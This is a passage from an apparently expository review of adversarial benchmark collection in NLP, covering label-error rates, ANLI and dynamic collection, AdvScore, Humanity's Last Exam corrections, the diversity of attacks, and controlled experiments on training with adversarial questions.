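Sampling takes little work, but it doesn't limit the error rate among the questions counted as model errors. Suppose a writer marks the wrong answer on 10% of questions, half the limit, and the model fails on 20% of the rest. A question can have many wrong answers, so the model will rarely choose the same one as the writer. Nearly all the mislabeled questions will therefore count as model errors, making up about 36% of the total. The study's bonus added to this risk because it rewarded writers for each question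 that the model answered wrongly.

The sampling rule also affects small contributors unevenly. The 741 writers averaged about 200 questions each, of which about 40 would be checked. Someone who wrote 25 questions would have about five checked, and one fault among those would be enough for all 25 to be discarded.

Wallace and colleagues validated every example, so their results show how much of the loss comes from adversarial writing. Workers submitted 11,000 hypotheses under each method. Validation removed 30% of those from standard collection (leaving 7,684), 35% from static adversarial collection (leaving 7,102) and 37% from dynamic collection (leaving 6,911). Trying to fool a model therefore added only five to seven percentage points. Most of the rejected material would have been a problem in any crowdsourced dataset, including those validated less strictly. Wallace and colleagues estimate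 that a dynamic example cost about twice as much as a standard one, because both writing and checking took longer.

The researchers had screened their workers before any of this checking. Wallace and colleagues required at least 100 completed tasks, a 97% approval rate and five correct NLI answers in a row. Kaushik and colleagues recruited only workers in the United States with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 98%.

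### Items on which people reasonably differ

A strict rule removes spam and wrong labels, but it also removes sentences that people understand in different ways. Assuming that validators answer independently, a label that 95% of people would choose survives ANLI's vote 99% of the time and Wallace's stricter vote 98% of the time. For a label that only 70% would choose, the rates are 78% and 56%.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, separate careless labels from unclear instructions and from legitimate disagreement. Their example of such disagreement is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would probably say no, but some regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. Bowman and Dahl cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several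 NLI datasets.

ANLI's development set contains a similar case. A short story says that Greg, who is filling in a survey, "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing". The hypothesis says that he gave some of it. The writer intended a contradiction, and both validators agreed, because in conversation "some" usually implies "not all". The model answered "entailment", which is correct in formal logic, where anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it. Under the campaign's rules, this is a confirmed model error, but the two labels differ because they follow different conventions for reading "some". More validators would not have changed the outcome if they all read the word in the everyday way.

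Labels can also become wrong over time. Another passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same title. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. Both validators accepted this as definitely correct, which it was in 2019, but a model that correctly rejects it based on the films' ages in 2026 would be marked wrong.

Selecting examples that models get wrong raises the share of examples whose labels people dispute. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using AFLite, a program that removes easy examples from existing datasets. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a chosen model's numerical representations of the examples, using a random part of the data for each classifier. It deletes the examples that most of these classifiers label correctly,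 then repeats the process. Phang and colleagues ran it with 18 models. In two NLI datasets with five human labels per example, filtering with stronger models left examples on which people agreed less. The researchers could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels and asking models to predict how people's answers divide. Contested items could then be kept, because they would not need a single correct answer. Each item would cost more to label, and the fooling rate would need a new definition, since a model could be partly right.

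Wallace and colleagues reduced the problem in advance by merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label. For their final test set, which researchers wrote, they collected 15 crowd labels per item and dropped the 21 items on which nine or fewer people chose the correct label. They then gathered five new labels per item to measure human accuracy, which was 93.2%. Reusing the first 15 labels would have inflated this figure, because they had already used those labels to remove the items people found hardest.

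### Tests made from one model's errors

A test can be unfair even if all its labels are correct. Suppose that two models each fail on 10% of inputs, independently. On a test made only of the first model's errors, the first scores zero and the second scores 90%, although they are equally accurate overall.

Bowman and Dahl argue that such a test rewards models for being "different without being better". Developers could, for example, train a new model on data that the target model never used, so that it makes different mistakes. They also object that the test will leave out any skill the target model has already mastered, so a new model that lacked this skill would not lose any points.

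ANLI's results fit the first objection. Nie and colleagues trained both kinds of target model, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same data, which included all three rounds.

| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard NLI data (MNLI) | 86.0% | 91.0% | 5.0 points |
| Round 1 (BERT's errors) | 57.4% | 73.8% | 16.4 points |
| Round 2 (RoBERTa's errors) | 48.3% | 48.9% | 0.6 points |
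| Round 3 (RoBERTa's errors) | 43.5% | 44.4% | 0.9 points |

RoBERTa's lead over BERT is three times as large on BERT's errors as on standard data, and it almost disappears on RoBERTa's own errors. The target model may not account for the whole change, because the rounds also differ in difficulty. But before training on a round's data, the RoBERTa models did worse than BERT on their own errors. On the second round's test set, they scored 19.3%, compared with 32.6% for a BERT model that had also been trained on the first round but no later ones.

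Phang and colleagues tested a wider range of models, none of which had trained on ANLI. In the second and third rounds, most scored at about chance, while RoBERTa scored well below it. Difficulty alone would not explain RoBERTa's score, because a model that cannot solve an item should still guess correctly a third of the time.

Their filtering experiments support the same conclusion and cover far more models. Phang and colleagues filtered a dataset with a model, then ranked all 18 models on the remaining examples. The model used as the filter never rose in the ranking, and all but the weakest filtering model fell several places. The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Part of this instability is noise, because the scores after filtering are so close together that a few items can change a model's rank. On MNLI, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but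 none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered the data.

These studies don't rule out adversarial tests. Phang and colleagues found that ANLI was harder for every model they tried, but stronger models still tended to do better on it. They recommend comparing a wide range of models and not using the target model to measure a test's difficulty.

Using several target models should also help, but only if they differ. ANLI's later rounds used several, but all were RoBERTas, so weaknesses common to that family remained. Phang and colleagues expect that a more varied set of models would spread the disadvantage more evenly. Such a set would cost more and would still favour items with disputed labels.

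Bowman and Dahl instead propose that people write examples to fool each of several systems, and that the organisers compare how hard it was to find valid errors in each. Every system would face attacks designed for it, so no single model would be at a disadvantage.

### Comparing models with people

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, judge a test by how much better people do on it than models in general. Their measure, AdvScore, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the skill of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the same set of right and wrong answers. The probability of a correct answer is

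p = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(β − θ)))

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, and γ measures how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. An ambiguous question, such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", tends to have a γ near zero, since even a very knowledgeable person may give the answer that the author did not have in mind.

The score of a question is then

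AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is the probability of success for a typical above-average person minus that for a typical above-average model. The discount δ is larger if highly skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly. The bonus κ is larger for questions that better separate skilled from unskilled test-takers. Sung and colleagues define κ through an integral over all skill levels, which in this model simplifies to κ = 1 − exp(−γ).

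They scored four datasets with answers from people and ten language models. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

| Dataset | μ | δ | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA, written for the study | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can* | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2, claims for fact-checking | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle, general-knowledge questions | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

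A negative score means the models did better than the people. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, and the Quizbowl questions' score fell sharply between 2020 and 2024. The comparison ends with models from 2024, so newer models would probably lower the scores further. AdvQA's lead also calls for some caution, because Sung and colleagues used AdvScore to reward the people who wrote its questions.

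AdvScore exposes unfair selection by giving a low μ to questions that fool only their original target, since other models can answer them. The discount for disagreement has little effect, as even the largest average δ in the table lowers a score by only about a tenth. A badly written question loses more through μ, because people fail on it too. The main obstacle to using AdvScore widely is that many people have to answer the questions, whereas most campaigns collect only a few validators' labels.

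### Separate workers and hidden language models

ANLI uses some writers' examples only in the test set, to guard against models that learn writers' habits. Separating writers from validators also helps, by protecting the labels. Wallace and colleagues barred workers from doing both jobs because reading other people's hypotheses might influence the ones they wrote. The separation also stops writers from approving their own work or learning as validators which doubtful items tend to pass.

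These precautions assume that workers answer independently, which is less certain if many of them consult the same chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowds, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The rate was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed some cases.

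The survey measures how many researchers noticed the problem, not how many texts were affected. To show how common the problem is, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific said they used them to answer open-ended questions.

Researchers mostly relied on weak evidence to spot such texts. Of the 44, 64% mentioned a style that seemed machine-written, and 64% mentioned unusually fast work. Only five used detection software, which is also unreliable. Among those who had taken precautions, about two thirds warned workers against using language models and about a third disabled copying and pasting, but a determined worker can get around both. Of the 44, 57% excluded the suspected texts, while 14% kept them without any special treatment.

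Workers' use of chatbots is mainly a problem for newer campaigns, since ANLI and the two 2021 studies by Kaushik and Wallace predate ChatGPT. Its effect on adversarial collection is uncertain. A bonus for fooling the model gives workers little reason to submit bland machine-written sentences that the model will label correctly. But a worker can also ask a chatbot for trick sentences, which turns the campaign into an automated attack that the researchers mistake for human writing.

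Validation may be more vulnerable, because a validator who only selects a label leaves no prose to inspect. If the validator relies on a chatbot that makes the same mistake as the target model, the validator will reject an example that really did fool the model. The remaining examples would then underrepresent the weaknesses that language models share, which are the most important ones to find. Nobody has measured how often this happens in adversarial campaigns. Supervised sessions offer some protection, and Sung and colleagues gathered part of their human answers at an in-person competition.

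### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Expert writers face the same selection problem as crowds. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. According to Scale AI, which helped create it, the organisers tested candidate questions on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. This left 13,000 questions for human review, from which the organisers chose 3,000 for the first release.

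FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). The exam's makers later ran their own check and reported an error rate of 18%.

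Selection could produce an error rate of 30% even if the writers were fairly reliable. Suppose they gave a wrong answer to 10% of the questions they submitted, and the models failed on 27% of the rest. The models would rarely give the same wrong answer as the writer, so about 29% of the questions that got past them would have a wrong official answer. Expert review should have removed many of these, but reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports.

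Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), working at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, re-examined the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted every question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. For another 1,143, two independent teams proposed repairs and the in-house experts settled on a corrected version. The other 689 remained unresolved. Nearly three quarters of the questions therefore did not pass unchanged, but their official answers were not necessarily wrong, because a repair could concern the wording of the question and some of the unresolved items may be sound.

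After the corrections, eight leading models gained 7–10 percentage points on average over the exam, and 30–40 points on the items where the original question or answer had been wrong. Many of their apparent failures were therefore due to errors in the exam. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when looking for mistakes and considering repairs. An error in the official answer was easier to notice if the models agreed on a different one.

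## Analyses of the collected texts: how varied the attacks are

Even a collection with perfect labels is of limited use if all its texts exploit the same weakness. If a thousand sarcastic reviews fool a sentiment classifier, researchers learn that it can't handle sarcasm, which the first dozen had already shown, but nothing about how it handles negation or slang. The fooling rate doesn't measure this variety, because the thousandth sarcastic review counts as much as the first. Researchers have to analyse the texts themselves to find out how varied the attacks are.

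### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct words, or distinct pairs of neighbouring words, in a collection. This number rises when texts are longer, and also when they repeat one trick with different words. For example, the reviews "Nobody could call this soup bland", "Nobody could call this hotel dirty" and "Nobody could call this film dull" all praise something by denying a complaint, but each adds new words to the count.

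Another measure is the average similarity between each text and its closest match in the collection, based on shared word sequences. It would detect the repeated opening but not a paraphrase such as "It would take an odd person to find this film dull".

Researchers measure the variety of sentence structure by analysing the grammar of each sentence with a program and comparing the results. The three reviews share one structure and the paraphrase has another, although all four use the same trick.

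Researchers can also compare the texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent them. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a large average distance between embeddings suggests a varied collection. But the distance partly reflects the topic, so reviews of a soup, a hotel and a film may be far apart even if they fool the classifier in the same way.

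Only hand-labelling identifies the tricks directly. An expert reads each text and records what makes it difficult. This is slow, the results depend on the choice of categories, and it misses differences within a category.

Counting the categories is not enough, because one of them may contain nearly everything. The effective number of categories takes the balance into account. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the categories, it is

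exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the entropy of the categories' shares of the attacks. Suppose ten attacks fall into four categories, with seven in one category and one in each of the others. Then H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94, and exp(0.94) ≈ 2.6. This means the collection is about as varied as one spread evenly over 2.6 categories, while an even split over all four would give exactly 4.

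### Why rewards might narrow the attacks, or widen them

Bowman and Dahl expect selecting examples by model errors to reduce variety. They call this selection "mode-seeking (as opposed to mass covering)", meaning that examples concentrate where the target model is weakest instead of covering the whole task. A bonus also gives writers a reason to repeat a trick that has worked, since it will probably work again. Some of Vidgen's hate-speech writers gave this reason when defending their templates.

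Nie and colleagues are more optimistic about the crowd and call untrained writers "remarkably creative at finding and exploiting weaknesses". But a writer can be creative in finding a weakness and then exploit it repeatedly. Dynamic collection is a better answer to Bowman and Dahl. Writers can keep using the same trick against a fixed model, but the trick should stop working once the model has been retrained on it, so they then need to find another.

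The alternatives to adversarial collection also have gaps. Bowman and Dahl say that standard crowdsourcing produces many repetitive, easy cases, while experts tend to write examples of phenomena that researchers already study.

### Offensive messages with and without a target model

Dinan and colleagues had people label 100 standard messages and 100 from the first adversarial round without knowing which were which. A message could have several labels.

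| Feature of the message | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Requires knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |
| Bullying | 60% | 28% |
| Attack on a protected group | 16% | 25% |
| Attack on another group | 18% | 16% |
| Sexual content | 8% | 14% |
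| Violent content | 10% | 15% |

One adversarial message used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. Others relied on readers knowing, for instance, that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

The fall in bullying is far too large to be due to chance. The increases in figurative language and attacks on protected groups are less certain, because samples of 100 can easily differ by eight or nine points.

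The last five rows describe kinds of offence. Dividing each percentage by its column's total for these rows gives each kind's share. The effective number of kinds, calculated from these shares, is 3.7 for the standard messages and 4.8 for the adversarial ones, out of a possible 5. Writers with no classifier to beat mostly wrote personal insults, while those trying to beat one spread their attacks more evenly across the five kinds.

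Part of the difference may come from assigned topics rather than from the classifier. To increase variety, Dinan and colleagues gave adversarial writers a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, half of the time. They mention doing this only for the adversarial collection.

Using a list of common obscenities to check all the messages, Dinan and colleagues found profanity in 18.2% of standard messages but only 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of those in the three adversarial rounds. The original classifier already recognised swearing, so profane messages rarely got past it. This supports Bowman and Dahl's objection that adversarially collected data leaves out whatever the target model already handles well.

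Crowdworkers kept using negation after retraining. The word "not" appeared in 5.8% of first-round messages, 5.5% of second-round messages and 9.8% of third-round messages, compared with 2.8% of standard messages.

### Which questions writers stopped asking

Kaushik and colleagues assigned writers to groups at random, so differences between the questions should come from the task rather than the writers. The table counts the first words of questions in three sets of 1,130. The middle column covers a random sample of the questions written against BERT, whether or not they fooled it.

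| First word | Standard | Written against BERT | Written against BERT and fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

The middle column separates the writers' choices from the effect of selection. Writers who faced BERT asked fewer "when" questions, probably because they noticed that it answered them well. Keeping only the successful questions then halved the number that remained. The pattern was similar for the other target model, ELECTRA, with questions about dates falling from 223 to 157 and then to 86. A set of successful attacks is therefore narrower than the set of questions that writers tried.

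Kaushik and colleagues also sorted samples of 100 questions by type. Seven of the standard questions required numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of those written against BERT and 11 of those that fooled it. They suggest that BERT was weak at numerical reasoning and that writers took advantage of this. If so, numerical questions should have been more common among those that fooled BERT than among all those written against it. They were less common, although a difference of seven could be chance. Numerical reasoning is not typical of adversarial questions in general, since questions written against ELECTRA showed no increase. Nine in the random selection and eight of the successful ones were numerical, compared with ten in the standard sample.

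A few workers asked about the structure of the passage, although the instructions told them not to. One asked for the number that was "one digit less than the largest number in the passage". Validators removed most such questions. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the bonus skews what people write, and suggest giving writers an existing question to edit.

### Kinds of inference in ANLI

These two comparisons concern variety at one stage of collection or across a few rounds of simple word counts. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) examined how the kinds of attack changed as ANLI's target models changed in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*. A linguist spent several hundred hours labelling all 3,200 examples in the three development sets, using 40 tags in five main groups. The linguist applied a tag only if the feature helped determine the correct label. The *Toolbox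 Murders* item, for example, has tags for ages, outside facts and wordplay.

| Main group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical: dates, ages, counting | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic: word meaning, negation, comparison, idioms | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference: who or what a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky: word order, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
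| Reasoning: outside facts, plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

Numerical inference is less common in the third round because the new kinds of text involve fewer numbers, rather than because the models learned to handle numbers and writers moved on. It appears in 39.7% of that round's examples based on Wikipedia, about the same as in the first two rounds, but in 17.2% of those based on news, 10.5% for how-to guides and 3.5% for fiction. Williams and colleagues suggest that retraining may have caused the drop between the first two rounds, from 40.8% to 38.5%, but a change that small could be chance.

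The rise in basic inferences from 31.4% to 41.2% is better evidence that writers changed their approach, because both rounds used Wikipedia and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The cause could be the retraining or the switch from BERT to RoBERTa.

If every tag counts once, the effective number of main groups is 4.8 out of 5 in the first two rounds and 4.5 in the third, so writers used a broad mix of inference types. They could still have repeated a few tricks within each group, which is too broad to show this. Wordplay became somewhat more common after the first round. Williams and colleagues cite a claim that a person's initials, MALO, can be rearranged to spell "loam". This kind of attack is new, but it is odd and reveals little about ordinary reading.

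A second expert independently labelled 200 of the examples. The two experts agreed 92% of the time on the main groups and 75% on the finer tags. These rates count it as agreement when neither expert used a tag, which inflates them for rare tags, so the finer tags are considerably less reliable.

To see which kinds of examples stayed hard, Williams and colleagues measured the probability that models from 2020 gave to the correct label. For RoBERTa from the third round, the best model they tested, the average was 0.52 on numerical examples, 0.41 on reference and 0.44 or 0.45 on the other three groups, compared with 0.33 for an even guess. Across all the models, they judged reference to be the hardest group, followed by tricky and reasoning. Within reasoning, statements of opinion were hardest, and examples that relied on facts missing from the passage were harder than those about plausible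 everyday events.

### Twenty rounds with fixed and changing targets

The most direct test of the two predictions comes from the 20 rounds run by Wallace and colleagues, who used different workers for each collection method. They reduced the three datasets to the same size before comparing them.

| Measure | Standard | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
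| Distinct word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Complexity of sentence structure | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of high-overlap hypotheses that are entailed | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The vocabulary figures are weak evidence of variety. Dynamic hypotheses were 20% longer than standard ones but contained only 10% more distinct word pairs, so the extra length could explain the whole increase.

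The similarity scores, which use BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, are more informative. Hypotheses written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than those written with no model, as Bowman and Dahl would expect, while those written against the changing model were the least alike. The difference between the fixed-model and changing-model scores is statistically significant but small, at 2.4 points on a 100-point scale.

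Wallace and colleagues describe the dynamic data as more varied in syntax, but their score measures complexity. It is the average number of left-hand branches between the top of a sentence's grammatical tree and each word, so a set of complex sentences would score high even if they all had the same structure. The score still shows that writers responded to the changing target, because it rose over the 20 rounds of dynamic collection and stayed roughly level with the other two methods. They may have done so mainly by writing longer and more involved sentences.

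The last two rows cover patterns that give the answer away. One test, also used for ANLI, is how well a model does without seeing the passage. Always choosing the more common label, "not entailed", would have been right for 58.5% of standard, 56.3% of static and 54.6% of dynamic hypotheses. If the validation data had the same balance, the model beat this strategy by 17, 13 and 15 points, respectively. By this measure, dynamic data was only slightly better than standard data.

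The other pattern concerns hypotheses that share more than 90% of their words with the passage. A model can learn to label these as entailed without understanding them. Adversarial writing removed most of this clue. In the standard data, these hypotheses were entailed 13 points more often than hypotheses in general, but the gap was 5 points in the static data and 2 in the dynamic data.

The results favour a changing target over a fixed one, but the measured gain in variety is modest. Nobody labelled the hypotheses by type of attack, so the scores can't show how many different tricks the writers used. Models trained on the dynamic data did best on an expert-written test, which is indirect evidence that this data covered more of the task. All the hypotheses concerned the same ten passages, and writers with fresh passages might have less need to look for new tricks.

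### Who writes the attacks

Writers' backgrounds also affect which attacks they think of. Recent evidence comes mostly from red-teaming of chatbots. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul, a group that many South Koreans regard as less able. In sessions of two to two and a half hours, participants drew on their own experiences of discrimination to try to make chatbots express this prejudice. Everyone in the study came from the stereotyped group, so it does not show how many of these attacks outsiders would have missed.

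Background can also affect validation. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. A panel of outsiders might therefore reject attacks that had succeeded. However, insiders recruited for the work reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, although many also felt empowered by it.

Most people who build attack datasets have much more uniform backgrounds. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused such datasets. All had computer science backgrounds, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming language models. Nineteen studied only single prompts, not longer conversations. One, who was collecting social stigmas, kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and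 to people living in the United States.

Studies that reuse a dataset can inherit its narrow selection of texts. One interviewee found that BeaverTails, a widely used dataset of harmful questions, listed more than 100 harmful actions but that most entries reworded the same ones. Another had the same complaint about AdvBench, a popular set of attack prompts. These are practitioners' impressions rather than measurements of the texts.

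*Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 15 red-teamers, describes a similar gap. Few of them used user research to decide which harms to look for, and some tried to imagine the users' point of view instead.

None of these interview studies measures how much a more varied team would add. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed range from those with no stated requirement for expertise to those that use licensed professionals, and from half an hour of work to two weeks. But their experiment kept expertise fixed, so it can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the instructions.

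The number of writers can also be misleading if a few people supply most of the successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues had between 104 and 121 workers for each method, and the fooling rate against their fixed model still varied from round to round. They attribute this to differences between workers but do not say how large the differences were, so it is unclear whether a small group usually supplies most of the successful attacks.

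The effective-number formula could help answer that question, using each writer's share of the confirmed successes instead of each category's share. If ten of 100 writers supply 80% of the successes, and successes are spread evenly among those ten and among the other 90, the campaign has the equivalent of about 26 equally productive writers. Campaigns that pay a bonus for each success already have the necessary records.

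## Controlled experiments: what training on the examples does

Campaigns usually compare a new model with the one it replaced, so an improvement could come just from more training data. In a controlled experiment, researchers also collect standard data on the same passages and train the same kind of model on similar amounts of each kind of data. Two such experiments from 2021 seemed to reach opposite conclusions. In question answering, Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial data usually made models worse on tests not designed to fool a model. In NLI, Wallace and colleagues found that adversarial data made models better, provided that collection went on long enough.

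### One round of questions against a fixed model

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar language model, and the third wrote questions without seeing a model. All three used the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Writers earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage, and the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question their model got wrong. The third group had no such bonus, so the experiment measures the combined effect of seeing a model's answers and being paid extra to fool it.

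Both target models had learned from 23,100 questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, and they were about equally accurate.

The researchers then built three training sets for each target model. If three of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, for example, those three went into a "fooling" set. Three drawn at random from the same five went into a "random" set, and three of the standard questions about the passage went into a "standard" set. All three sets therefore have the same number of questions about each passage, 11,330 in total for BERT and 14,556 for ELECTRA.

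Comparing the random and standard sets shows the effect of people trying to fool a model as they write, while comparing the fooling and random sets shows the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded. The second comparison probably understates the effect of selection, because the two sets overlap. BERT's training passages had an average of 3.3 fooling questions each, so if the random set was drawn from all five questions per passage, at least two thirds of it had also fooled BERT.

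### Results on adversarial, standard and outside tests

The main score is exact match, the percentage of questions for which a model gives precisely the answer the writer marked. Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on three adversarial test sets from *Beat the AI*, whose writers had tried to fool RoBERTa, BERT and an older model called BiDAF. They report that RoBERTa scored 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points higher on these tests after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on standard questions. These figures match the paper's results for models that also trained on the original 23,100 questions. Without those questions, the gains were 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points.

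The random set produced nearly the same gains (8.5, 11.3 and 8.0 points). The improvement on adversarial tests therefore came mostly from how people wrote the questions, and keeping only those that fooled the model added little. On new standard questions, RoBERTa scored 67.9% after training on the fooling set, 72.5% after the random set and 74.4% after the standard set.

The researchers also used 12 existing datasets from a 2019 competition on how well question-answering models handle unfamiliar material. The table shows RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training on the three sets for BERT.

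| Test set | Material | Fooling | Random | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | Biomedical research | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| DROP | Arithmetic and counting | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| RelationExtraction | Facts about people and things | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| RACE | School English exams | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| TextbookQA | Science textbooks | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
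| HotpotQA | Facts from two Wikipedia articles | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| NewsQA | News reports | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA | Quiz questions with web results | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| Average | | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Models trained on the standard set did better than those trained on the fooling set on every dataset except DROP. DROP's questions are also adversarial, and many of them need arithmetic, which was also more common in the questions written against BERT.

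Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. That fits the gains on adversarial tests but not the losses on outside tests. There, models trained on the fooling set scored 5.9 points below those trained on the standard set and 4.6 points below those trained on the random set, so most of the loss came from selecting successful questions. These questions covered a narrower range (few asked about dates, for example), and more of them probably had wrong answers marked.

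The averages follow the same order in other parts of the experiment. With ELECTRA as the target, RoBERTa averaged 43.4 after training on the fooling set, 45.0 after the random set and 45.6 after the standard set. The differences were larger when BERT was trained on the questions written against it. Its averages were 23.4, 30.2 and 33.2, in the same order.

### Mixing in ordinary data

Developers would rarely train a model on adversarial questions alone, so Kaushik and colleagues also added each set to the 23,100 original questions. The table again shows exact-match scores for RoBERTa, with the three adversarial tests and the 12 outside datasets averaged.

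| Training data | Adversarial tests | Outside datasets | New standard questions | Original kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling only | 32.8 | 38.0 | 67.9 | 41.4 |
| Random only | 33.5 | 42.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Standard only | 24.3 | 43.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |
| Original only | 26.7 | 46.6 | 32.7 | 73.5 |
| Original + fooling | 36.9 | 42.2 | 58.3 | 72.6 |
| Original + random | 37.0 | 47.0 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
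| Original + standard | 28.7 | 47.7 | 75.0 | 73.0 |

Adding the original data almost eliminated the loss on the original kind of question, but not on other questions. On the new standard questions, the model trained on original and fooling questions scored nearly 17 points lower than the one trained on original and standard questions. On the outside datasets, adding the fooling questions to the original ones made the model do worse than training on the original questions alone.

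Adding the random set worked much better. It kept the whole gain on adversarial tests, and scores on the outside datasets were less than a point lower than with added standard questions. A campaign that wants training data should therefore keep its writers' valid but unsuccessful attempts, which require no extra writing.

These results may not hold for every model. When ELECTRA trained on questions written against BERT, its gains on the adversarial tests were no longer statistically significant once the researchers added the original data. When it trained on questions written against ELECTRA itself, it did no better on those tests than when it trained on standard questions. After training on the original questions plus those that fooled BERT, ELECTRA and BERT have almost identical published scores on 11 of the 12 outside datasets. This suggests a copying error, so RoBERTa's scores are safer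 to use for that comparison.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round was too few to show what adversarial collection could do. To make 20 rounds affordable, they used only ten passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older books. The passages included scientific descriptions, biography, history and fiction.

The target model was a RoBERTa. The standard, static and dynamic groups each wrote 550 hypotheses per round, and each round took about 24 hours. The groups worked in parallel, at the same times of day. The researchers do not say whether they assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups might have differed in skill.

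For the main test, three of the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages, without a model to fool. The researchers then trained a model on each group's data up to each round to see how the benefit changed as the data grew.

For the first four rounds, standard data produced the most accurate model. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. The best dynamic model reached 84.4% accuracy, which implies about 79% for standard data. The model trained on static adversarial data fell between the two, and all the differences were statistically significant. More data can't explain the result, because the standard group had the most hypotheses left after validation.

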